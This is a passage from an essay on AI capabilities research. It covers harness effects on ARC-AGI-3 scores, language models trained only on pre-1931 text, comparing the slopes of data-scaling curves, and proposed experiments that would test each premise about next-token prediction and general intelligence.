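A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol's scores rose when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history.

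ARC Prize reports Standard harness and Provider Adapter results separately because they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed less experience than people, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800 for what was originally a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people in the tests earned about $13 for each game they attempted.

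This is strong evidence against the complaint that finished models can't learn quickly from context, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. It has little bearing on how much data it took to build Astra, the main subject of premise 3. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

A high score could also come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train a model on them. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier sets of puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, though the prompt never mentioned it. To reduce this risk, the foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. If a developer did train on thousands of lookalike games, they should be counted as part of the model's training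 data, but nobody could detect them from the score alone.

Low scores are ambiguous too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, a model that learns well can still fail because it reads the grid badly. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. With a specially engineered harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, so it could evidently read the board. On another game it scored 0 with or without that harness.

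### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can also limit what a model knows by training it only on text from before a certain date. If the text stops in 1930, the model has read nothing about digital computers, so any programming skill must come from generalising. This is relevant to premise 2 because it shows what a model learns from predicting text beyond what the text contains.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it's 1930 won't work, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

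In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on web text. For a programming test, they trained similar pairs of models at several scales. Each model saw a few Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each new problem.

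The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That is a little generalisation, but much less than people manage. Grace Hopper, for example, finished her master's degree in 1930 and became one of the first computer programmers in 1944. The weak result still isn't good evidence against premise 2. A defender could again blame the scale, because 260 billion tokens is less than 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to train its larger V4 model.

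A more ambitious version would test whether a model can make discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence for premise 2, but failure would be only weak evidence against it, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also didn't arrive at the theory.

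It's also hard to set such a test without giving hints. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* trained a model on text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then rewarded it for reasoning about experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. Choosing those results takes knowledge of what came later, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results mattered.

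Later knowledge can also leak into the text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *A Language Model from 1913* by stripping library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text. To teach their model to follow instructions, they used only answers built from the words of old documents and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

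They then checked for leaks by measuring how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, in bits per byte. Models trained on old text did worse on events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model did about equally well across the whole period. This shows that the cutoff has an effect, though not that every leak is gone.

Transcription errors in old text are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Some of the gap between Talkie and its twin therefore comes from poor transcription. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on standard tests.

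The supply of old text also limits this design. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If discoveries require a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, nobody can run the experiment with a cutoff of 1930. Researchers could still use the old text to test premise 4 by training two otherwise identical networks on it with different objectives and then teaching both to program.

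### Comparing slopes

A comparison at a single amount of data can pick the wrong method. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halves method A's excess loss and cuts method B's by 60 percent:

| Distinct tokens | A's excess loss (nats) | B's excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.06 | 0.03 |

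At 100 million tokens, method B looks slightly worse than method A. But B could match the performance A reaches at a trillion tokens with only about 135 billion, less than a seventh as many, and the saving would keep growing with more data. In the Chinchilla formula, B has the larger exponent β.

If two methods' learning curves have the same exponent, one method needs a constant multiple of the other's data. Kim and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they improved ordinary training, with similar data savings from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The theory of latent prediction implies that it should have a steeper curve than token prediction, because its advantage in Korchinski and colleagues' artificial grammar grows with the number of hidden levels a network has to learn. Most tests of new objectives on real language have used only one amount of data, usually a large one. Training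 the same network with each objective on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens would be a much better test of premise 4, and would be cheap for a large developer.

The slopes of children's learning curves could also help show what evolution contributed. Suppose evolution gave children the equivalent of having already read 10 billion tokens. Going from 10 million words heard to 100 million would add about 120 million tokens, which would raise the total by only 1.2 percent. By Chinchilla's exponent, the excess loss would then fall by about a third of 1 percent. Children learn far more than that between the ages of one and thirteen, so their priors can't work simply like extra reading. Priors that make each word more informative would fit better, but their effects would look much like those of a better learning algorithm. Children's brains also mature over those years, which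 makes their learning curves harder to interpret.

The slope of loss against dataset size is easy to mismeasure. If researchers tune their training settings for large datasets and then use them on small ones, the small-data results will be worse than they should be and the curve will look too steep. A wrong estimate of the unavoidable loss also changes the slope, so it's safer to plot the error rate on test problems alongside the loss.

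### Learning a field from one textbook

A student can learn the basics of a subject from one textbook and some exercises. Giving a trained model the same book would test the claim that models can't learn efficiently after training.

The subject would have to be new to the model, either invented by researchers or developed after the model's training text ends. A book of 200,000 words is about 270,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token prompt. Students who know the prerequisites would study the book for a term, and then they and the model would attempt problems that the book doesn't answer. The model should also take the test before reading the book, so that it gets no credit for what it could already work out.

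The model can study by having the book in its prompt during the test, or by training on the book and then taking the test without it. The second is closer to what a student does, and it addresses Wyeth's suspicion that models can't keep learning from one conversation to the next. Researchers could then teach the model a second and a third book and check whether it still remembered the first.

The closest experiment to this so far used much more than a textbook. *talkie-1930-coder* trained Talkie on 100,000 records of software problems being worked through step by step. The resulting model solved an average of 20 out of 446 problems from a version of SWE-bench, or 4.5 percent. Fixing any modern software is remarkable for a model pretrained on text from before 1931, but no human programmer needs 100,000 worked examples to start fixing bugs. The score alone also doesn't show how much the old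 text helped. Training the modern twin and an untrained network on the same examples would help measure that.

Failure in the textbook test would be more informative than success, because a model brings far more background knowledge to the book than any student does. Tsvi similarly says that a person who could do everything current models can do would also manage many new tasks that current models fail. If the model passed, critics could reply that the subject was too close to something it had already read, as they could with any new programming language that resembles Python. Researchers would therefore need subjects that differ from familiar ones by varying amounts, a difference that Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty is meant to capture. Even a clear pass would not settle premise 3 as a claim about pretraining, because building the model would still have taken trillions of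 tokens.

### Results that would decide each premise

Premise 1 is about a perfect predictor that nobody can build, so experiments can test it only in artificial worlds small enough for a computer to calculate the perfect predictions. The thresholds below for the other premises are somewhat arbitrary, and researchers should agree on them before running the experiments.

| Premise | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
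|---|---|---|
| 1. A perfect predictor of text would have to be generally intelligent | In small artificial worlds, an exact predictor of written records can do every task that the records' writers could do | In those worlds, the exact predictor still fails at tasks the writers could do, for example because it mistakes its own choices for evidence |
| 2. Low loss brings general intelligence in practice | As loss falls, models trained only on old text learn modern skills from a few lessons, and eventually do so as well as an ordinary adult | Over several tenfold increases in training, loss keeps falling while scores on unfamiliar kinds of task level off far below an ordinary adult's |
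| 3. The method needs far more data than another possible learner | Another method that people can run, starting with no more knowledge, reaches the same broad competence from a hundredth of the text | Next-token training, with as much computation and tuning as it can use, reaches an adult's competence from a few hundred million tokens |
| 4. The objective is the cause | With the same network and text, changing only the objective gives a steeper data curve and at least a tenfold saving on tests of reasoning | Larger networks, better priors or better-chosen text close most of the gap under next-token training, while new objectives save less than a factor of two even when text is scarce |
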